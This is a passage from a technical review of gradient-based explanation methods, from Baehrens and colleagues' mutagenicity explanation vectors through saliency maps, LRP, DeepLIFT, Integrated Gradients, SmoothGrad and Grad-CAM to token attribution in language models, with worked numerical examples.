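Baehrens and colleagues concluded that a chemist could have discovered the toxicophores from the ranking. That is plausible, but the chemist would also have had to separate them from other candidates. The nine toxicophores have an average rank of 19, so finding them all means reading at least 23 entries, including at least 14 that are not on the list of toxicophores. Some of those may also cause mutations, but the paper does not assess them.

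The aromatic nitrosamine ranked 81st. Baehrens and colleagues say this is because very few compounds contained the group and too few of those were in the training set. They repeated the experiment with ten other random splits and say this confirmed the results, but they do not report whether the nitrosamine ranked higher in any of those splits, which would have tested their explanation.

Later work indirectly supports this interpretation. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* calculates a removal score for each chemical group by masking it. The isocyanate group always received a negative score, although it is a recognised toxicophore. Only nine training molecules contained it, and seven of them were non-toxic. So a different kind of score failed on another rare group, which suggests that the models had learned the wrong thing and the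 explanations reflected it correctly.

### What agreement with chemistry can show

Comparing the explanations with known chemistry is a joint test of the model and the explanation method. The explanations agreed with chemistry on 14 of 15 substructures, which is good evidence that both worked, since errors in one would rarely cancel errors in the other. When an explanation disagrees with chemistry, as for the nitrosamine, the comparison alone cannot show whether the model or the method was wrong.

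The chemical evidence was not entirely independent either. Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Genotoxic Impurities Part 2* describes how Kazius and colleagues used data mining and expert knowledge to derive their list from Ames results for 4,337 compounds. The Gaussian process therefore recovered patterns that other researchers had found in the same kind of data. A much simpler analysis, such as comparing how often each substructure occurs in mutagens and non-mutagens, might have recovered many of them too, but Baehrens and colleagues did not report one.

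The ranking also combines thousands of local explanations into a global one. It shows that the gradients are right on average, but many of the individual vectors could still be wrong.

Work on matched molecular pairs, which are pairs of molecules that differ by one small change, shows that a change's average effect can hide large differences between molecules. Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction-driven matched molecular pairs to interpret QSARs*, used a model's predictions to find changes that usually reduce an unwanted property, then applied them to eight molecules. For toxicity to aquatic life, 96–100% of the resulting molecules had a lower predicted toxicity. For inhibition of the liver enzyme CYP3A4, only 16–52% had the intended result. Part of the gap arises because any decrease in toxicity counted as a success, while an inhibitor had to become a non-inhibitor.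 They also point out that replacing hydrogen with chlorine can have different effects on an aromatic ring and in a reactive group, and that their method averages over such contexts.

### Steroids and epoxides

Local explanations were most necessary for the result on steroids, compounds with a backbone of four fused carbon rings, which include many hormones. Epoxides, small rings of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, generally make compounds mutagenic. Baehrens and colleagues found positive gradients for almost all non-steroids with an epoxide, but slightly negative gradients for almost all steroids with one. Glatt, Jung and Oesch had discussed steroids' immunity to this effect in 1983, but no one had built that knowledge into the model.

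An RBF kernel allows such an exception because each prediction depends mostly on similar training compounds, which for a steroid are often other steroids. A linear model of the same counts would have a single coefficient for the epoxide, so its effect would have the same sign for every compound.

Baehrens et al. repeated the comparison with randomly chosen compounds in place of the steroids, to check that the difference was not just due to comparing a small group with a large one. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates the probability of a difference at least this large if both groups had the same distribution, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are.

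| Substructure | Groups compared | p-value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxide | Steroids and non-steroids | 0.00 | 23.14 |
| Epoxide | Random compounds and the rest | 0.12 | 11.08 |
| Aliphatic nitrosamine | Steroids and non-steroids | 0.00 | 12.51 |
| Aliphatic nitrosamine | Random compounds and the rest | 0.16 | 5.07 |

The p-values are more informative than the divergences. Two random samples from the same distribution should have a divergence near zero, so a value of 11.08 for random compounds suggests that much of the measured divergence is noise. Baehrens and colleagues also added a small number to every histogram bin to keep the divergence finite, and the result depends on that number.

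Aliphatic nitrosamines had a weaker effect in steroids than elsewhere, but the effect was less clearly absent. Baehrens and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this in the pharmaceutical literature. It is the only finding from the three experiments that might have been new to chemistry, and they presented it as a possibility.

The gradients in steroids could also be small only because the model predicted with high confidence that most steroids are harmless. That could explain the nitrosamine result, but it cannot fully explain the epoxide result, because high confidence shrinks a gradient without changing its sign, and the epoxide gradients in steroids were slightly negative. Differentiating the model's mean score instead of its probability would remove most of this ambiguity.

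Steroids are not the only exception. The safety assessment *Flavouring Group Evaluation 82 Revision 2 (FGE.82Rev2)* cites clearly negative Ames results for caryophyllene oxide, a flavouring that contains an epoxide. It also cites results for two forms of methyl epoxycinnamate that have the same groups in different spatial arrangements. Only the trans form was mutagenic, in several bacterial strains. A model that only counts substructures must give both forms the same prediction and gradient, so no explanation of that model could reveal the difference.

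### Adding a whole group

Baehrens and colleagues concluded from the gradients that adding toxicophores to the test compounds would increase the predicted probability of mutagenicity. The gradient alone does not establish this, because it describes the effect of a very small change in a count, and toxicophores can only be added whole. For example, a molecule can have one nitro group or two, but not a number in between.

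Adding one substructure to a compound is a larger step than it looks because Baehrens et al. first rescaled each feature by its standard deviation. Suppose 1% of compounds contain a substructure, each of them once. The standard deviation of the count is then about 0.1, so adding one substructure moves the rescaled feature by about 10 units. If the gradient is 0.2, the linear estimate is that the probability will rise by 2, which is impossible. The sign of the estimate may still be right, but the model could also behave quite differently so far from the original compound.

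Rescaling also affects the ranking. If adding either of two substructures changes the probability at the same rate, but one occurs in 10% of compounds and the other in 0.1%, the rescaled gradient is more than nine times as large for the common one. This may have contributed to the low rank of the rare aromatic nitrosamine.

A direct check would be to raise the count by one and run the model again. This would still be approximate because a real modification usually changes several counts at once. For example, turning an aromatic nitro group into an amine removes one toxicophore and adds another.

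Most of the 142 counts are zero for any particular molecule. The gradient for an absent group estimates what adding it would do, which is useful to a chemist designing a new compound. Someone who wants to know which part of the existing molecule led to the prediction should look only at the groups it contains.

### Later use in chemistry

Chemists already knew the general idea. A poster from Optibrium (2007) pictured a model's predictions as a surface and used the surface's shape around a molecule to identify the most influential features. It noted that these features can vary from one molecule to another if the model is non-linear.

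Ahlberg Helgee and colleagues, who published a similar measure in 2009, later used it to change molecules. Their program finds the substructure with the largest gradient component, cuts it out, and builds replacements from parts of similar compounds with known test results. It then runs the model on each complete new molecule. The gradient only suggests where to make a change, and the new prediction shows whether the change worked, according to the model. They also tested their measure on data simulated from known formulas. Because the correct derivative is known for such data, an error in the explanation can be traced to the model or to the method, which is not possible with real compounds.

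Hansen, Baehrens and colleagues (2011) tried a different kind of explanation in *Visual Interpretation of Kernel-Based Prediction Models*. They explained a prediction by showing the training compounds that had most influenced it. A chemist can judge whether those compounds are relevant without imagining a fractional change in a count.

Webb and colleagues ran the model on fragments of the molecule and combinations of those fragments, because a molecule may contain two toxicophores, and removing either one may then leave the prediction unchanged. This is like the "1 OR 1" example, where the gradient was also zero. They also stressed that such methods identify the cause of the prediction, which matches the cause of the mutations only if the model is good enough.

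Neural networks have since let researchers score individual atoms instead of predefined counts. *Accurate Clinical Toxicity Prediction using Multi-task Deep Neural Nets* (2022) cites DeepTox, a network whose gradients researchers used to extract toxicophores. *BARTSmiles* (2022) describes a language model trained on molecules written as text. Its developers used a dataset of 6,512 Ames results, the same number as in the 2010 experiment, and explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. In most compounds with an aromatic nitro group, the method highlighted the group's nitrogen and one of its oxygens, but it missed the known toxicophores in some other compounds.

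*Interpreting Neural Network Models for Toxicity Prediction by Extracting Learned Chemical Features* partly separates errors in the model from errors in the explanation. It compares a network trained on experimental Ames results with one trained on the outputs of Derek Nexus, an expert system with rules about toxic substructures, and tests whether Integrated Gradients gives high scores to the atoms named in those rules. For the network trained on experiments, the median area under the curve was 0.905 among correctly predicted mutagens, which means that an atom named in a rule usually scored higher than one that was not, but 27% of compounds fell below 0.8. The areas were somewhat higher for the network trained on Derek Nexus outputs. Since that network had been taught the rules used to judge the explanations, the difference suggests that some of the errors for the network trained on experiments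 came from what it had learned.

*Transformer-CNN* instead proposes that if an explanation looks chemically reasonable, one can trust that the model relies on real relationships between structure and activity. This inference holds only if the explanation method is already known to be reliable, so the explanation's chemical plausibility cannot also serve as evidence for the method.

Shapley scores also recover some well-known toxicophores, so recovering them does not show that the gradient is better than other scores. In 2026, *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* reported that aromatic nitro groups, epoxides and aromatic amines were among the fragments with the highest Shapley scores, both in a random forest and in a neural network. All three are among the nine toxicophores near the top of the 2010 ranking. *From QSAR to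 deep learning*, which describes an online tool for predicting mutagenicity, scores atoms by removing them.

Gradient-based scores are still used alongside these methods. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) averages gradients along a path and, for one mutagenic compound, gives the highest score to the nitrogen of a nitro group. Other parts of the molecule count against mutagenicity, and for some predictions the interpretation depends heavily on which reference output is used for comparison. *ToxLens* (2026) applies GradientSHAP, which combines gradients with ideas from Shapley scores, to ten test molecules for each kind of toxicity. The paper uses the scores to diagnose its model and states that the sample is too small to support conclusions about how the compounds cause harm.

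## How did the gradient become a family of methods for neural networks?

The algorithm that trains neural networks, backpropagation, already computes gradients, so explaining a network's prediction by its gradient takes almost no extra machinery. A network consists of layers of units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the layer below, multiplied by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a simple function g, such as a ReLU. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back through the layers. If unit i feeds several units j, the chain rule gives

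∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · g′(zⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j, zⱼ is the total that enters unit j's function, and g′(zⱼ) is the slope of the function there. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the weights. For an explanation, we leave the weights alone and continue back to the inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and nudging each one separately would mean running the network that many times. Backpropagation gives all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass.

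Two small functions show how the later methods differ. The first, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), is the ramp f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), a network with a single ReLU. Its output rises with x until both reach 1, then stays at 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. The second is the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2).

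### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to image recognition. They used a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. To explain a class score S, they differentiated it with respect to every pixel and displayed the result as an image, the saliency map:

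M(pixel) = max over the colour channels of |∂S/∂(pixel, channel)|.

They cite Baehrens and colleagues, saying that "a similar technique" had already served for Bayesian classification.

A saliency map differs from an explanation vector in two ways. It takes the absolute value of the gradient, so it shows where a small change would matter but not whether lightening or darkening the pixel would raise the score. It also uses the gradient of S, the score before the softmax, which turns the class scores into probabilities. Like the log-odds in the logistic example, this score can keep changing when the probability has levelled off. But if brightening a pixel raises every class's score equally, the map marks that pixel even though the probabilities stay the same. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) suggest subtracting the average across classes from each class's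 last-layer weights, which removes such common effects without changing the probabilities.

Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects. They learned the colours of the most and least salient pixels, used these to separate the object from the background, and drew a box around it. With five guesses allowed per image, their error was 46.4%. The winner of that year's competition had an error of 29.9%, and their own entry from the year before had 50.0%. Both of those systems had learned from hand-drawn boxes. So the maps do tend to fall on the object, although the colour step also contributed to the result.

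Variants soon appeared that changed the backward pass. Normally, a ReLU passes the derivative back only if it is active. Deconvolutional networks, an earlier visualisation method, instead pass a signal back only if it is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both an active ReLU and a positive signal. The resulting pictures are sharper, but Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that discarding negative signals can hide inputs that count against the class.

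### Dividing the output among the inputs

The gradient shows how sensitive the output is to each input, but not how much of the output each input accounts for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with amounts x₁ and x₂ put into two investments, which will together be worth 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so any new money should go into the second. But if an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final $115,000 will come from the first. They call the gradient a local attribution and the breakdown of the total a global one, though both explain a single case.

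Gradient times input gives the second answer. The score is

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ,

a linear estimate of how much the output would lose if xᵢ went to zero. For the product at (2, 3), the scores are (6, 6). Each is correct as a removal score, because setting either input to 0 takes the output from 6 to 0. Together they add up to 12, twice the output, because both scores include the whole joint effect.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes a side effect of multiplying the gradient by the input image. If black has the value 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the model recognises the ball correctly. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map, which may then look sharp even if the gradient has no edges there.

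Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is another way to divide a model's output among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues, including Klaus-Robert Müller, who also co-wrote the 2010 paper, argued in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) that explanation vectors did not suit their purpose. They wanted pixel scores that add up to the prediction, but the gradient at a point is not directly related to the output's value there. The gradient may also point toward a nearby peak instead of the decision boundary.

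LRP gives the output unit a relevance equal to f(x). Each unit then hands its relevance down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

The total zⱼ includes the bias, so the bias receives a share, and the pixel scores add up to f(x) minus the biases' shares. Because the fraction becomes very large when zⱼ is near zero, the ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a small number ε. Another version, the αβ-rule, weights positive and negative contributions separately.

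For many networks the ε-rule turns out to be gradient times input. Suppose a unit's relevance equals its output times its derivative, Rⱼ = xⱼ · ∂f/∂xⱼ, which is true at the output, where the derivative is 1. Substituting this into the rule gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (xⱼ/zⱼ) · ∂f/∂xⱼ.

This is the backpropagation formula multiplied by xᵢ, with xⱼ/zⱼ in place of the slope g′(zⱼ). For a ReLU the two are equal, because both are 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. The same relation therefore holds at every layer down to the pixels.

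So LRP equals gradient times input if it uses the ε-rule with a negligible ε, counts the biases in the denominators, starts from the score before the softmax, and runs on a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs. The equality also holds if the network uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. Shrikumar and colleagues stated the result in 2016 for all piecewise linear functions, which is slightly too broad. A function that rises to 1 and then stays flat is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 the ratio of its output to its input is 1/2 and its slope is 0. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) give other proofs of the equivalence for ReLU networks.

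With other activation functions, the two methods can differ greatly. At z = 0.01, the logistic function has a slope of 0.25, but its ratio of output to input is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful scores for networks built from such units.

### When the output has levelled off

At x = 2 on the ramp, the gradient, gradient times input and ε-LRP are all 0, even though lowering x to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. The cause is saturation, which also made the gradient small for the confident prediction at (3, 1) in the logistic example. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients deal with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline.

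DeepLIFT, in the version that Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, runs the network on both the input and the baseline, which they call a reference. It then goes backwards as backpropagation does, but its Rescale rule replaces each slope g′(z) with the average slope between the two runs,

(g(z) − g(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰),

where z⁰ is the unit's total on the reference. At the end it multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ⁰. On the ramp with a reference of 0, the total entering the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, an average slope of 1/2. The weights before and after it are both −1, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the full change in the output.

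The average slope also avoids sudden jumps. For max(0, x − 10), gradient times input jumps from 0 at x = 9.9 to 10.1 at x = 10.1, where the output is only 0.1. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives 0.1 at x = 10.1.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, keeps the true gradient and averages it along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

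Between 0 and 2, the ramp has slope 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest, so its average slope is 1/2. Multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1. For the product, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 3 along the line and averages 1.5. Multiplying by x₁ = 2 gives a score of 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ averages 1, and multiplying by x₂ = 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to the output of 6.

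Integrated Gradients scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline to the input. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually bring the total within 5% of that change, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. If we take the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps, as their formula does, each score for the product is 3(1 + 1/m), which gives 3.15 with 20 steps and 3.01 with 300.

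DeepLIFT is faster than Integrated Gradients because it needs only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximates Integrated Gradients well, but not when the network multiplies signals together, as some networks for text do. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does not cover products, so the scores no longer add up to the change in output. The first version of DeepLIFT, in 2016, had a product rule, which gives (3, 3) in the example.

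DeepLIFT reduces to gradient times input under narrower conditions than LRP does. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a zero reference matches ε-LRP if the network has no biases and no multiplications, and every non-linear function gives 0 at 0. If those functions are all ReLUs, both methods equal gradient times input. Integrated Gradients from zero also gives the same result, because halving the input of such a network halves the output, and the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. The methods disagree on the ramp because it has a bias inside its ReLU.

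The price of DeepLIFT's speed is that its scores can depend on how a network computes a function. Consider

- max(0, ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), and
- max(0, ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Sundararajan and colleagues use this pair of networks, which give the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and a zero reference, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because equal functions have equal gradients.

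They raise the same objection to LRP, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats it, but whether the objection holds depends on the version of the LRP rule. LRP gives the same two conflicting answers as DeepLIFT if it leaves the biases out of the denominators. With the biases included, it equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

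### Choosing a baseline and a path

Integrated Gradients avoids the saturation problem only if the output changes somewhere between the baseline and the input. With a baseline of 1 on the ramp, it gives 0 again, because the output is the same at 1 and at 2. The scores for the product also depend on the baseline. They are (2, 3) from (1, 1), and (0, 6) from (2, 0), where x₁ scores 0 because it already has its final value. Both pairs satisfy completeness, since each sums to the change in output from its own baseline.

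Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. A low score alone is not enough, because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can also score zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the explanation would reflect the disturbance. With a black image, however, xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0 for every black pixel in the input, which brings back the problem of the black ball.

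To choose a baseline, Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used blank images for handwritten digits. For DNA, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the sequence, in which case they averaged the scores. A later method, Expected Gradients, averages over baselines from the dataset, so the result doesn't depend on a single baseline, but it takes many more passes through the network.

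*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples baselines from the line between a starting reference and the input to limit computation. This gives more weight to gradients near the input. With uniform sampling, the ramp's score falls from 1 to 0.25 and the product's scores fall from (3, 3) to (2, 2). Saturation partly returns because half the baselines on the ramp lie on its flat part.

The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can give different scores. If x₁ rises to 2 first and x₂ then rises to 3, the product's scores are (0, 6), because changing x₁ does nothing while x₂ is 0. The reverse order gives (6, 0). Averaging the scores from the two orders gives the Shapley scores, (3, 3). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore describes path methods as the continuous counterpart of Shapley scores.

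Integrated Gradients and the Shapley scores do not always agree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients from zero gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller all along the straight line from zero to that point, while the Shapley scores are (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but they call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues thought that both inputs should get credit. They added a second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately to approximate the Shapley scores better.

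For images, the straight path used by Integrated Gradients brightens every pixel at the same rate, and erratic gradients along it can leave speckles in the map. Several methods therefore use a different path. Blur Integrated Gradients goes from a blurred image to a sharp one, and Guided Integrated Gradients avoids regions with large gradients. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) splits the image into components by singular value decomposition and adds the strongest first. It reports cleaner maps with almost no extra computation.

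Other methods change how much weight each gradient gets. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reweights exact gradients and identifies IDGI, which uses squared gradients as weights, as the most similar method. According to *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), methods that sample many baselines or paths still run the model on one point at a time and average afterwards.

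Every smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, so completeness does not show which path is best. Neither does a cleaner map.

### Noise, and which frequencies survive

Maps of plain gradients also look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, although the network's classification stayed correct throughout. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the image:

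(1/n) Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues (2017) averaged the gradient over copies of an image with random noise added, to reduce the speckles in the gradient map. This resembles the averaging over a small cube that Baehrens and colleagues proposed in 2010. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye and acknowledged that the speckles might be a true description of how the network decides.

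SmoothGrad does little about saturation. On the ramp at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.3 gives a score of 0.0004, because it almost never moves x below 1. For the product, the average gradient stays at (3, 2).

The noise can also create errors. If a pixel is at maximum brightness, half of the noisy copies give it a value that no real image has. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle to such samples, puts the proportion as high as 12.6%, and adapts the sampling to reduce it.

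Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain why the noise level matters so much. They treat the model's output as a sum of waves. A wave's frequency is how rapidly it rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not how much fine detail the picture contains. The slope of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so differentiating magnifies a wave in proportion to its frequency ω. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which shrinks high frequencies the most. Together, the two effects leave a band of frequencies that depends on σ.

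For example, if f = sin(x₁) + 0.05 sin(100x₂) and we start at (0, 0), changing the second feature alone can move the output by at most 0.05, while changing the first alone can move it by up to 1.

| Noise level σ | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 3.033 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.000 |

The plain gradient ranks x₂ first, moderate noise reverses the ranking, and heavy noise removes nearly everything. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can produce such contradictions. They propose either choosing the σ whose band best matches the frequencies in the model or combining maps from several bands, a method they call SpectralLens. The first option gives everyone the same rule for setting σ, but they caution that it maximises the information extracted, which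 a person may not find relevant.

They also prefer squared gradients because squaring keeps positive and negative slopes from cancelling, although the scores then no longer show direction. They argue that the sign was unreliable anyway, since the sign of an averaged gradient can depend on how far the averaging extends. For x(4 − x) at x = 3, the gradient is −2, but the average gradient from 0 to 3 is +1. Both signs are informative here, because a small increase in x from 3 lowers the output, while moving x from 0 to 3 raises it. The user has to know which comparison the sign refers to.

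### Telling one class from another

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog". They moved the explanation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer. That layer consists of feature maps, small grids that record where in the image the network has detected each learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score y over the Z cells of each feature map Aᵏ, and uses the average as that map's weight:

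αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏ(cell), and map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The final ReLU keeps only the evidence in favour of the class.

The resulting map is coarse. In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so it can locate the cat but cannot show that its stripes matter. They add detail by multiplying the map by the output of guided backpropagation, but the combined map then also leaves out negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

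On ImageNet, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.5% for the network's first guess, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the same network's saliency maps. An earlier method, CAM, had an error of 57.2%, but it works only on a particular architecture, and retraining the network to fit that architecture had raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM needs no retraining, and the two methods coincide on networks with CAM's architecture. An accurate box shows that the map falls on the object, but does not establish that the network relied on the object.

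Averaging the gradient also loses information about individual cells. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with values 2 and 3, and the output is their product. The gradients are 3 and 2, which average 2.5, and multiplying each cell's value by this average gives the map (5, 7.5). The cell with the larger value gets the higher score, although both are equally necessary. If the gradients are all zero, as on the ramp, the map is blank.

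The table puts the methods side by side on the two examples, with a zero baseline where they need one.

| Method | Ramp at 2 | Product at (2, 3) | Backward passes | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | (3, 2) | 1 | nothing |
| Gradient times input | 0 | (6, 6) | 1 | nothing, but zero acts as the baseline |
| LRP, ε-rule | 0 | needs an extra rule | 1 | the propagation rule |
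| DeepLIFT | 1 | (3, 3) with the 2016 product rule | 1 | baseline and rules |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | (3, 3) | 20–300 | baseline and path |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.3 | 0.0004 | (3, 2) | about 50 | noise level |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | (5, 7.5) | 1, to the chosen layer | layer |

### Smoothing the map or smoothing the network

The methods above reduce speckle in the explanation without changing the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that much of the speckle comes from the network itself, because ReLUs create sharp changes in its output. They trained otherwise identical networks with a smoothed ReLU, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)), where a smaller β gives a gentler bend. The plain gradients of the smoother networks were less speckled.

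They measured a map's graininess by its average spatial frequency, which is higher when the map has more fine detail. They defined the "explanation gap" as the difference in average spatial frequency between a method's map and the plain gradient's, and used it to estimate how far the method departs from the model's own gradient. The results below, in their units, are for a convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

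| Method | Graininess, ReLU network | Gap | Graininess, smoothed network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

The plain gradient of the smoothed network describes that network exactly and is less grainy than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network. But it doesn't describe the ReLU network, so only someone who can still choose how to train the model can use this remedy. The ReLU networks also typically trained faster.

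The gap is a limited measure of faithfulness, even to the gradient, because two equally grainy maps can highlight different pixels. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT have gaps near zero, yet on the ramp they give 1 where the gradient gives 0. A large gap is more informative, because maps with different amounts of detail cannot be the same. Of the methods applied to two networks already trained on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both, 0.130 for a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and 0.041 for a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches). SmoothGrad's gap on the transformer was only 0.001, so the added noise hardly changed how grainy the map was there.

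## How are gradients used to explain language models?

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. We can differentiate everything the model computes from these embeddings with respect to them, but not with respect to the words themselves, because a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, cannot change by a small amount. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) cites Baehrens and colleagues, along with a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues, for the gradient as a measure of a token's importance.

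### From a vector to one number per word

The gradient for one token has as many entries as its embedding, often thousands, but readers want a single number per token. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists several ways to compute one. The table applies them to two words in a film review, using made-up two-entry embeddings. The output is the classifier's score for "negative review".

| | "film" | "dull" |
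|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.2, 0.1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient | (3, −3) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| L1 norm (sum of absolute values) | 6 | 1 |
| L2 norm (length) | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.3 | 1.5 |

Both norms rank "film" first, and the other two measures rank "dull" first. The L2 norm is the gradient's length, the fastest rate at which the score could change. The product is gradient times input, summed over the embedding's entries, with zero as the baseline. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the norm a measure of sensitivity and the product a measure of saliency. The classifier is very sensitive to the embedding of "film", but that embedding is so small that it contributes little. The mean is harder to justify, because it describes the effect of raising every number in the embedding equally, which is an arbitrary direction.

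Norms are also never negative, so unlike the product, they cannot separate words that raise the prediction from words that lower it (*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2024).

A zero embedding usually doesn't correspond to a word, so it may be more natural to consider replacing one word with another. If "bright" has the embedding (−1, 1), replacing "dull" with "bright" changes the embedding by (−3, 0), and the gradient predicts that the score will fall by 1.5. This is a large step, like adding a whole nitro group to a molecule, so the linear estimate may be poor.

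### Which output to explain

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a separate classification over the whole vocabulary, so each token of the answer needs its own explanation. For an answer of several tokens, *ABLE* (2026) instead differentiates the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

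It is often useful to ask why the model chose one token rather than another, such as "has" rather than "have". *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes Yin and Neubig's contrastive gradient, which is the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' scores. If the gradient with respect to an earlier word is (2, 1) for the score of "has" and (2, −1) for "have", the contrastive gradient is (0, 2). The subtraction removes the shared part, which would favour any form of the verb.

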